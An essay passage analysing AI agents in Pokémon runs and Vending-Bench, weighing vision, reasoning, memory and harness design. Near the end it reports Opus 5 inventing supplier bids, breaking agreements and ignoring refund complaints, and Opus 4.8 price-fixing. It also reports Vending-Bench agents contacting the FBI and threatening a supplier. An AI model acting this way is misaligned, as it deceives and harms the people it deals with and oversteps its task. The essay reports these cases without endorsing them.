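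The results are one person's observations, and the author did not score the runs. Running 2,000 steps cost about $30 and was enough to choose a first creature and reach the next city, so most runs covered only the opening of the game. They are good evidence about what each component did, but only weakly support conclusions about which model was better.

### Runs with more help

Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls this first run a development run, because Zhang kept changing the harness while the model played. He revised the prompt heavily, even reminding the model to use Surf, a move for crossing water, when a long route had water in the middle. The model won on 2 May after 813 hours. On 22 May Zhang started again with a newer version of the model and left the harness unchanged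 throughout the run, which took 406.5 hours.

One objection to the first run was that a harness patched during play might not be able to get through the whole game without further changes. In the second run, the finished harness did so with nobody adjusting it. But it contained everything Zhang had learned from watching the model fail for 813 hours.

OpenAI's o3 also finished Pokémon Red in 2025, in a custom harness about as rich as Gemini's. When o3 finished, Claude Opus 4 had been playing Red for almost as long in a much sparser harness and had earned three badges.

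| Run | Harness | Steps | Hours | Steps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | Rich, changed during play | 106,505 | 813 | 131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | Rich, fixed | 36,801 | 406.5 | 91 |
| o3, Red | Rich | about 18,000 | 388 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4, Red, unfinished | Sparse | about 54,000 | 380 | 142 |

GPT-5 then finished Red in 6,470 steps, and GPT-5.1 reportedly finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps over 108 hours. Opus 4 took 54,000 steps to earn three badges, so the gap between the companies' models seems very large.

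The amount of play in a step varies with the model and its harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually pressed one button per step, while a model with a pathfinder can cross a cave floor in one. If the harness hands a battle or a puzzle to a second copy of the model, that copy's work may not count as steps. Models also vary in how long they think before they act. o3 took about a third as many steps per hour as Opus 4, so each of its steps must have involved much more activity.

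Hours are no better as a measure, since they depend on how fast a company's servers run and how much text the model writes. Gemini's second run was twice as good as its first when measured in hours, but nearly three times as good when measured in steps. Neither figure shows how much of the improvement came from the better harness and how much from the newer model.

The best evidence from these runs is how o3 performed in two different harnesses. In the sparse harness of *Research Notes*, it spent 800 steps and about $100 mistaking something else for a Pokémon Center, and the author doubted that it would ever escape such loops. In the rich harness, it finished the game. Nobody compared the two under controlled conditions, but the difference is too large to be mostly luck. It supports the engineering reply, at least for finishing this one game.

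### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) set out to make such comparisons fair in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. They say earlier projects used different games, harnesses and measures, so nobody could tell whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing its game in 173 hours was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. More than 100 teams took part in their competition, which ran in the second half of 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

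Half of the competition consisted of battles between two players, and the other half was speedrunning, which means finishing a game as fast as possible. The speedrun used Pokémon Emerald and ended at the first gym leader. Karten and colleagues divided the route into 15 milestones. The agent received the game's picture and a few facts about its Pokémon, such as their level and health, but no information about puzzles, items or moving obstacles. The game did not pause while the agent was thinking. Each competing team's system was also described along five dimensions: how it represents the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and any extra training of the model.

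The organisers made two comparisons that the streams lacked. In one, they changed the model but kept the same harness. All the times are for the same route.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best team with a language model in a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
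| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes, on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

In the other comparison, the organisers kept the models the same and changed the harness. Without a harness, the best models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. The organisers also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the general-purpose harnesses that companies offer programmers for using their models. The models lost track of their progress in these harnesses, although models of the same kind completed the route in the organisers' harness.

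Both the harness and the model matter. A good harness let models finish where they otherwise got nowhere. Within that harness, the choice of model changed the time to finish by a factor of more than two, and of more than eight in Sonnet 4.5's slowest run.

The failure of the programmers' harnesses counts against the idea that a single good harness will serve for everything. Karten and colleagues conclude that long tasks in a game world seem to need a different design from coding sessions, with better long-term memory and more detailed plans that the agent keeps revising. That was true of the models of late 2025. Claude Fable 5 later won the first badge in FireRed in Hu's minimal harness, so models now need less of a harness for the opening of a Pokémon game.

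The standardised comparison also has weaknesses. The route covers only the opening of one game, and *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a later speedrunning benchmark, notes that the comparison is limited to a single title. Because the clock runs while the model thinks, a slow model does badly even if it chooses well. For example, the team Deepest used the fewest steps of the six that finished, 649 against the winner's 1,608, but came fifth. The April experiment also showed that using one harness for all models may not suit them all equally well.

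In the winning entry, a language model helped build a much faster system that played the game, whereas a harness is usually thought of as helping the language model itself play. Heatz had a language model split the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them with RL. The runner-up used RL alone. In the battles, too, the top teams relied on RL or on searching through possible moves. An LLM in a harness isn't the best way to finish Pokémon, but the specialised systems can't do anything else.

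### Jev and the choice between prepared options

In September 2026 two developers separately tested how little a model needs to contribute. Both used Jev, a decision model made by the company TypeSafe, which does not write text. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) describes a decision model as one that takes a situation and a set of options and returns one of the options, or a probability for each.

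Andrew Boyd, whose company sells a platform for building agents, ran the project that finished Pokémon Red. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev never saw the screen and only picked from a list of options, each with some facts attached. Claude Opus 5 read the logs and, when Jev got stuck, changed the options or the facts.

According to TecnoAndroid, the record of changes to the software had 474 entries, nearly all describing an error and its fix. Jev tried 53 times to go through a closed entrance near the end of the game, and it used the same staircase in a cave 124 times in ten minutes. Opus 5 cut the text that Jev received by about two thirds, replaced numbers with words, and slowed Jev's decisions from one a second to one every six seconds. Boyd also used good suggestions from viewers to improve the options.

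Most of the understanding of the game in this run was therefore in the software, and came from Opus 5, Boyd and the audience. Jev made the choices, and some of them may have been good. Comparing this run with one that picked at random from the same lists would show how much Jev's choices helped.

In a separate project, Christian Mathiesen first had Jev choose which button to press, and it never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. He then had the software read the game's memory and list the available actions, so that Jev only had to choose among them. This worked much better, and because the model was the same in both versions, the improvement came from the harness. On his page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen jokes that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line advertises his company, which makes guides to software products, but it describes the method fairly.

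The two projects show that finishing Pokémon Red requires very little of the model if the harness does enough. A finished game is therefore not evidence of executive function in the model until we know whether the model or the harness turned the game into a list of sensible options. The same doubt applies less strongly to Gemini's wins in 2025. Gemini read the screen, reasoned and chose which buttons to press, but Zhang had noticed its failures and written the instructions that prevented them.

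### Whose intelligence is in the harness

This evidence is compatible with the view that engineering will close the gap. When Gemini beat the game in May 2025, one commenter argued that the help was not cheating in any practical sense, because companies that deploy AI also have developers who notice where it fails and add special handling. Human players also rely on maps and guides. Some developers go further and see acting over long periods in a game world as a problem with the harness, not the model's size.

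But the same commenter concluded that if developers create an agent's competence by removing narrow obstacles one at a time, the competence will be specific to the goal they had in mind. This weakens the engineering reply as an argument about AGI, because an AGI would also have to handle tasks that come up once and that no developer has watched it fail at. Boyd's 474 corrections were practical for a game that never changes, but nobody would make that many for a report due in a few days.

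The objection is strong against some harnesses and fails against others, depending on whether the harness works unchanged on a different task and whether the model could have built it. A harness that passes either test adds little of its designers' knowledge of the particular task. If it passes both, it is hard to see why it should count as outside help.

Zhang's harness for Blue does badly on the test of transfer because part of it consisted of advice about Pokémon. The programmers' harnesses work on a wide range of coding tasks but did not carry over to Emerald. Hu's harness for Fable 5 does well, since it contains no map or route and Hu used it unchanged on both FireRed and the fan-made game. The model progressed more slowly in the fan-made game, but it had no help from a designer's knowledge of either game.

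Most of the recent research has tested whether a model can build its own harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhang's Gemini project went on from Blue to complete Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version, on its hard setting, and then Crystal without losing a battle. Zhang edited the harness at first, but the human share of the work shrank over time. By the Crystal run, the model was naming its own strategies, writing out truth tables for puzzles and turning tricks it had found into reusable routines.

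Continual Harness automates the rest of the process. The agent starts with almost nothing. While it plays, a separate call to the model rereads the record of play and rewrites the agent's prompt, notes, saved skills and helper agents, without restarting the game. According to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this closed most of the gap between a bare start and a harness an expert built by hand. That is the best evidence in Pokémon for the engineering reply, because it means a model can supply much of what human designers used to.

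In a later post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten applied the same design to 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which scores also depend heavily on the harness. In these games, 62% of the agent's actions came from skills it had saved. The design carried over from Pokémon and the agent wrote new skills for the puzzles, so this approach passes both tests to a fair degree. But the 62% measures how often the agent used its saved skills, not how much they improved its play.

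Self-construction works only if the model is good enough. According to the survey, Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini, stalled below 20% with the same method. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that makes its own tools as it works, did very well with Gemini 3 Pro, but its score fell by 68% when it tried to improve itself with the small model GPT-5-Nano. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) therefore recommends letting a capable model repair its own harness and bringing in a separate model when the agent is small, as Boyd did with Jev and Opus 5.

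This floor matters for the dispute over paradigms because a harness cannot make up for every weakness in a model. The harness a model can build depends on abilities close to the ones in dispute, such as noticing a failure, finding its cause and changing course, and those abilities must come from training. The reply that engineering is enough therefore depends on current training methods producing models above the floor, which they now do for games and coding tasks.

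Even when a model writes its own harness, people still have to decide what counts as an improvement. *Self-Harness* (2026) had fixed models propose changes to their own harnesses and accepted a change only if it held up on a set of tasks. Performance rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, without falling on tasks the model had not seen while making the changes. But the method allows only limited edits under fixed benchmarks, and the paper makes no claim about open-ended self-improvement. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) criticises earlier systems for deciding in advance which parts the model could edit. In its own setup, one model both does the tasks and rewrites its harness, starting from a minimal version, but it still gets feedback on its attempts. An agent gets plenty of such feedback in Pokémon, where it earns badges and reaches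 new towns, but little in a month-long research project.

Some researchers avoid both the hand-built harness and the expert's feedback. *ASH* describes an agent that plays Pokémon Emerald and, when it gets stuck, finds relevant videos on the internet and learns from them. The agent kept making progress over several hours of play, while a general-purpose model reached almost no milestones. It learned how to pass obstacles from the people who made the videos rather than from its designers. It also learns through further training, which goes beyond what a harness does.

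The simplest reply to the objection is to point to a model that hardly needs a harness. People who follow these runs say Fable 5 beat FireRed in just over 50 hours using only screenshots. GPT-5.5 took about an hour longer on the same game with a great deal of help from its harness, and Opus 4.7 had needed 325 hours to beat Red with light help. If these times are right, Fable 5 played without the maps and tools and was no slower. But some viewers suspect that its training data included records of earlier AI runs, which nobody outside the company can confirm or rule out. If it did, the model's weights now contain some of what designers once wrote into harnesses.

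## Whether the failures came from poor sight or poor reasoning

A model can get stuck in a room because it can't see the door or because it sees the door but never thinks of trying it, and the two failures have different implications for AGI forecasts. Poor sight is an ordinary target for training, and one commenter under *Research Notes* thought that a company could fix it within a year if it tried hard. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* cited poor executive function as the reason to think that a paradigm was missing. If Claude failed mostly because of poor sight, that argument loses most of its evidence.

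o3 was very good at guessing where a photograph was taken, yet in the game it could mistake a bed for a staircase. Another commenter under *Research Notes* offered a plausible, ordinary explanation, guessing that the images in training data are mostly photographs and that models receive images at low resolution. Even a person would struggle to read a screenshot or a page of text shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The commenter expected companies to fix this soon, because an agent that works with web pages has to be able to see them.

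Spatial reasoning, which means working out where things are and how to get between them, is harder to classify. *Research Notes* describes a test that replaced the screenshot with data from the game's memory showing which squares block movement. The models still could not turn the data into a usable map. A developer running a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw it reason that a character stood below it at (8,3), that it was at (8,2), and that it should therefore move up to (8,1). The model had the right coordinates, so better vision would not have helped.

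### Four places where models got stuck

The game begins in a bedroom with a staircase in the back right corner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and usually o3 went straight to the bed in the lower left or a plant in the lower right, stating confidently that the stairs were there. They typically wandered for another 50 to 70 steps before finding the real stairs, largely by accident. Better sight would have fixed nearly all of this. On the one attempt when o3 recognised the staircase, it walked straight there. But on another attempt, o3 spent hundreds of steps in the room, still convinced that the bed was the staircase. A person with bad eyesight might make the same mistake at first, but would realise it after walking into the bed a few times.

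To reach Erika's gym, the player must use a move called Cut on a particular tree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run stalled at a tree of this kind in spring 2025. *Research Notes* says that bad vision almost certainly ended the run because Claude could not tell such a tree from the ordinary ones around it, though vision was not the only problem. Opus 4.5 saw much better but still circled the gym for about four days. It knew that Cut was involved somehow, so it tried to cut through the roof. Once, it walked right past the tree while looking for an open path, then noticed the tree minutes later on the way back, after giving up on finding a path.

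The tree looked the same on both passes, so the most likely explanation is that the model's goal affected what it noticed. Viewers saw this again in the Team Rocket hideout, where the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to the model's left. Opus 4.5 believed its goal was to the right, and although it stood at that spot dozens of times, it seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. Near the goal, it also confused arrow tiles with green boxes, though it could tell them apart elsewhere. People can miss things in a similar way, as in the well-known experiment where many viewers of a basketball game fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk across the court. The developer who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash could often get the model to see a feature, such as the red mat at an exit, just by mentioning it, without saying where it was. Sharper images would do little to fix this kind of problem.

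Sight mattered even less in Silph Co., where Opus 4.5 spent weeks rechecking floors for the Card Key. The model often failed to notice items on the ground, although the harness marked them with a small text label. When it did notice the key, it tended to dismiss it as an unimportant character. Viewers attributed the trouble to the model's belief that items on the ground were worthless, which no other Claude model shared. A player with perfect eyesight and the same belief would also have left the key. Poor memory contributed too, because the model could not keep track of the building's many floors.

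The boulder puzzles in Victory Road are the disputed case. The player opens the way by pushing a boulder onto a switch in the floor. According to one account by people who followed the stream, Opus 4.6 could not see the switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many squares for this, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

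Other viewers replied that Opus 4.6 did see the switch. In its written reasoning, it described a tile that looked different from the rest, guessed that the tile was an item or floor decoration, and moved on. Occasionally it guessed correctly that the tile might be a switch. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. Sometimes it thought of finding the right tile before moving the boulder, but then it turned to a ladder instead and went back to trying random positions.

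The second account is more convincing because it relies on what the model wrote, and a model that describes a tile has seen it, although the viewers were recalling this from memory. A player who needs to push a boulder onto something should suspect the one walkable tile that looks different. But poor sight also played a part. A child who has come this far in the game knows what an item looks like and can see at a glance that the tile isn't one, whereas Opus 4.6 had to guess each time. Opus 4.7 saw the switches clearly and got through, which suggests that better sight can make up for some weak reasoning. However, its harness had also changed, and it had no Dig move to leave the cave and reset the puzzles, so better sight may not be the only reason it succeeded.

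Poor sight explains less of these four failures as the models get newer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw so badly that its play revealed little about its executive function, as a commenter suspected in March 2025. By Opus 4.5 and 4.6, sight had improved enough for the models' play to show that they reasoned badly too.

### How well models see now

Opus 4.7 could recognise the trees that had stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it did not always realise that it could cut them. In Silph Co. it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out how to use the Card Key. Most people would have ruled out a conveyor belt because one makes no sense in that position. The model gave up, went elsewhere, and solved the problem when it came back.

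Claude Fable 5 won its first badge in Hu's test from plain screenshots, which no model could have done in early 2025. But a model that knows a famous game can recognise things in it from very little, so playing it well is not a clean test of sight. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu describes the model identifying an opponent as the boy from Route 3 who talks about his shorts, then trying to recall which Pokémon he has, though none of these details were on the screen.

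Standard tests can mislead in the same way. Another commenter under *Research Notes* asked models to describe a simple machined part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and several others missed obvious holes or described holes that did not exist, although many of these models matched some human experts on MMMU, a visual reasoning benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did significantly better.

More recent evidence comes from Butter-Bench, a test by Andon Labs in which a language model directs a robot through simple household tasks such as passing the butter. *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) reports that people completed the tasks 95% of the time and the best language model 40%. The post attributes the models' failures to weak spatial intelligence, since they would turn in circles until they became disoriented. The score also depends on planning, so it does not measure eyesight alone.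 But together with Opus 4.7's slow progress on the boulders, it suggests that spatial reasoning has improved less than the ability to recognise objects.

### Faults that better sight would not cure

Removing the pictures is one way to test for poor reasoning. Another developer had models play text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands, and reported the same problems as in Pokémon.

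Viewers repeatedly noticed four faults in how models played Pokémon. One was that models declared goals achieved when they were not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided it was past Mt. Moon when it was still in front of the mountain. It also marked a burgled house as explored without looking at the back half, and so missed the way forward for days. After hours of searching for a lift in the Team Rocket hideout, Opus 4.5 announced that a grey wall was the lift, although it had already seen the real one.

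Models also repeated actions that had failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its notes that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no passage through the eastern wall of Mt. Moon, but tried the wall again whenever it saw it. It preferred to visit places its notes mentioned often rather than explore new ones. In one stretch, it entered the cave, got stuck and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times. One viewer thought the model repeated itself more because it never became frustrated enough to try something else. Engadget described the end of an earlier run as an endless loop of bad decisions.

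The third fault was trusting an earlier mistake over the screen. The clearest example is o3 spending hundreds of steps looking for three balls in the wrong place, but all the models in *Research Notes* did it. They would see an assistant with glasses in the professor's laboratory, decide that he was Professor Oak, and keep acting on that belief for hundreds of steps, even though they all knew that Oak first appears in the grass north of the town. *Research Notes* concluded that the models could not treat their own knowledge as more credible than the text in their context window. o3's better memory for its context made this worse, because it remembered its mistakes too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped false beliefs most readily despite having the weakest sight, so seeing well and correcting mistakes are partly separate abilities.

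Finally, models pursued one goal at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not train its team while moving forward. Opus 4.5 collected the move Surf in the Safari Zone but left the gold teeth nearby, even though it had mentioned the move Strength earlier and knew it could trade the teeth for Strength. Much later it had to go back for them, and it used its notes to get there quickly.

Most of these faults had lessened by Opus 4.7, though none had gone completely. Opus 4.5 was already better at noticing when events in its context window were repeating, and 4.7 seemed better still. Opus 4.7 was also less likely to imagine that it saw what it was looking for. It understood that trainers start a battle when the player walks in front of them, so it could avoid them, whereas earlier Claude models had treated these battles as more or less random. *On Getting Unstuck* (2026) reports no clear breakthrough.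 In one boulder puzzle, Opus 4.7 had the position of the switch in both its notes and its saved screenshots, but still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

It also had a new fault: it gave up on puzzles too early. When it had trouble in a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, a move that lights up the cave for human players. The harness already marked the squares where the character could walk, so Flash made no difference. The model also moved back and forth between dungeons it could have solved one at a time. Within a single puzzle, the same readiness to try something else helped.

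Nobody measured how strong this habit was, and viewers disagreed about it. One thought that Opus 4.7 was slightly more stubborn than 4.6. Deciding whether to continue or leave is hard for any player, because it depends on how difficult the obstacle is and how long they have already spent on it. *Research Notes* found that models had little sense of either. Opus 4.7 may have learned that it should change course, but not when to do so.

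### What persistence can make up for

Opus 4.5 won eight badges despite all these faults, largely because it kept trying long after a person playing that badly would have given up. Viewers repeatedly declared the run doomed and asked the developer to step in, and then the model would stumble on the answer. In the Cinnabar Mansion, it found the key even though it never worked out how the switches affected the barriers and recorded many of its mistakes as facts.

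This works in Pokémon because the player can keep trying. If each attempt at a puzzle has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A player who fails loses only time and, if the whole team faints, half of their money.

Now suppose that each step of a job carries a 1% risk of an irreversible mistake. The probability of getting through 300 steps without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Many jobs are closer to this case. An accountant can't keep filing tax returns until one happens to be right, and a company may not get a second chance with a customer it has insulted. Even when a mistake can be undone, somebody has to notice it, and usually has to fix it before a deadline.

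Persistence has limits in Pokémon too. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model that repeats one wrong action has no chance, however long it continues. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* originally claimed that random button presses could finish the game. Its author withdrew the claim when commenters pointed out that the known attempts had involved human direction. Even leaving the first town is hard with random presses. They can also lead to situations that are almost impossible to escape, such as a battle in which the player's creature must keep using one weak move while the opponent heals. So Opus 4.5 needed patience and also enough competence to reach each obstacle, avoid ruining the game and vary its actions.

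### Vending-Bench

A test by Andon Labs can be used to look for the same faults in a task that has no pictures and is less forgiving of mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and tells a second AI agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. The model can see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and store unlimited notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

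Each of these tasks is easy, so the test mostly measures whether the model can keep doing them. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours without knowing the task beforehand. The score is net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
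| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best it kept track of stock and average sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the human player missed. Runs usually collapsed because of a small false belief. The agent received an email with a delivery date, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had come, and sent the second agent to stock the machine. The second agent reported an error because the goods were still on their way. The model only had to wait for the delivery notice or check again later.

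In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, and it answered every later prompt by repeating that the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave him one second to pay more than $30,000. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked for them only once, before they came. o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary text instead of using the tools, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Runs rarely recovered, though one Gemini 2.0 Flash run resumed business after hundreds of despairing messages.

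These collapses closely resemble Claude's behaviour in Mt. Moon, where it also formed a false belief and then explained away the evidence against it. In these collapses the evidence was text, so poor sight cannot be the cause. A full context window does not seem to be the cause either. Across the models, the average day on which sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.167) with the average day on which the memory filled up. With only nine models, that rules out a simple link but not every problem with memory. The human comparison is weaker still. The player reasonably thought bankruptcy very unlikely, but one run cannot show how often people fail.

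Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is now the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figures. According to TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the table with an average of $11,182. An agent that failed in its third week, as Sonnet did in its shortest run, could not earn nearly that much.

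Opus 5's result is still only about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn, a figure it calculated rather than took from an actual run. Andon Labs attributes the remaining gap mostly to weak analytical skill, since models have become better at staying coherent. If so, losing coherence, the main weakness of early 2025, has become a much smaller problem in this task, as it did in Pokémon.

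The balance alone is not enough to confirm this. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer test of vending agents, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of the difference between models may come from how willing each is to cheat or collude to make money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a competitive version of the test, Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Two months earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had found that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and also behaved better, with less price-fixing.

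## Memory and learning after training

Developers adjust a language model's weights in training and freeze them before release, so the model finishes even a long task with the same weights it had at the start. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of a user telling a chatbot that it did well, which does not change its weights. A chatbot can seem to remember someone from last month because the software around it saved text in a database and later added that text to the model's input.

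Whatever an agent learns during a task therefore has to survive outside the weights.

| Where | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | Until the developer trains the model again |
| Context window | Recent steps in full | Until the window fills up |
| Summary | The model's own short account of earlier steps | Until the next summary replaces it |
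| Notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | Until the model edits or deletes them |

The agent can lose a fact if the model leaves it out of the summary, records it incorrectly, or doesn't check the note when the fact is needed.

### How notes worked in Pokémon

After its second run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a new memory system with short-term and long-term text files that it could edit and archive. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that this improved its navigation. But on the third run, after its whole team fainted and the game returned it to a Pokémon Center it had used earlier, Claude still deleted its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it was past the cave. An equally confused human player would recognise the cave on walking back in, but Claude had nothing to recognise it by once the earlier visit had left its context window.

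Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made poor use of the memory it had. It seemed to recall little beyond the last few messages, although its context window held many more. It wrote notes diligently but seldom read them. Opus 4.5 was much better. It referred to events from the past 15 minutes, avoided obstacles it had just met, and could repeat a route once it had written down the directions. With good notes it could play almost like a person, but it depended entirely on the notes being right, and a single false one could delay it for days.

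Viewers compared Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on constant notes. One commenter added that people with this condition are usually much less employable than others, however well they reason, and thought the same was true of current AI. The comparison understates the problem because many people with anterograde amnesia still get better at a skill by practising it, even though they don't remember the practice, while a model with frozen weights does not. But it also overstates the problem, because a model starts the job with far more knowledge than any person has and so has less to learn.

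Both Claude models had frozen weights, so the improvement between them came from training before release. Some of what looked like a missing memory in March 2025 was a lack of skill in using notes, and developers supplied that skill without changing how the model stores what it learns.

### The case that models cannot learn a job

Learning a job takes much more than finishing a game with notes. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI could not learn an occupation, and that this gap was a main reason to expect AGI later than many of his guests did. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. The models did these tasks at about five out of ten and did not improve. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed what he and the audience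 liked and became very good.

Patel's main illustration is learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that a teacher sent each pupil away at the first mistake, wrote down what had gone wrong, and gave the notes to a new pupil. No notes would be good enough for the new pupil to play Charlie Parker from them. Patel thinks that rewriting a prompt to improve an LLM is like teaching this way.

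He found that models do learn within a session. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries did not preserve enough either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months such an AI would understand his channel as well as a human video editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

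In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that AI companies were paying for huge numbers of practice environments to teach models tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replied that a human worker is valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each such task or each laboratory's slides.

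The argument from companies' spending is weaker than the macrophage example. A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years still needs products to sell until then, so its purchases are weak evidence of what it expects later. Patel himself accepted that it makes sense to teach every copy of a model to use a browser once, in training. The macrophage example doesn't depend on companies' motives. Most jobs contain many small skills specific to one workplace, and models had no cheap and reliable way to learn them.

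Patel also became more specific about the remedy. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years after that. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers are still improving.

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay of November 2025 first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", makes a stronger claim. It counts fast learning from little data as part of general intelligence, so by its definition no collection of skills acquired slowly in training could amount to AGI. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large set of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself.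 On the essay's very generous assumption that a human professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, the human has about 23 years of practice and so learned more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players also suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because it kept facing the same few opponents, who learned how to beat it while it could not learn from them.

On this view, updating the weights during use would not be enough, because a system that learned 2,500 times more slowly than people do would still be useless on the job. The essay adds that many skills will never have enough data to make up for slow learning. For example, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, because of patients' privacy. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand.

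The evidence is far too weak to justify such a confident probability. AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, whereas an LLM starts a new task with everything it learned in pretraining. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang from a textbook and a dictionary, so its disadvantage was nowhere near 2,500-fold. That ratio measures how slowly RL improved a system trained on one game, even after it had imitated human players, rather than how much a trained model can learn from a few pages of text. The main weakness of learning from text this way is that it doesn't last. The probability also depends heavily on the definition of AGI. If AGI means an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, whether it must learn quickly depends on what that work requires.

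Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants the largest change. In a 2025 essay with David Silver and an interview with Patel that September, he argued that an intelligent system should learn from a continuous stream of its own experience. In his view, an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response to an action, and it has no goal in the world against which to check whether it was right. He also holds that animals have no separate training phase, and that a system that learned as they do would not need one. He thinks that anybody who understood a squirrel's mind would be most of the way to understanding a human one, because he sees language as a thin layer on top.

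Sutton's objection applies best to pretraining. An LLM that practises mathematics or programming under RL has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. But this learning stops on release, so his objection holds for models in use. This doesn't mean developers have to start again without LLMs, because a system can begin by imitating people and then learn from experience, as AlphaStar did.

### Longer contexts, better notes and retraining

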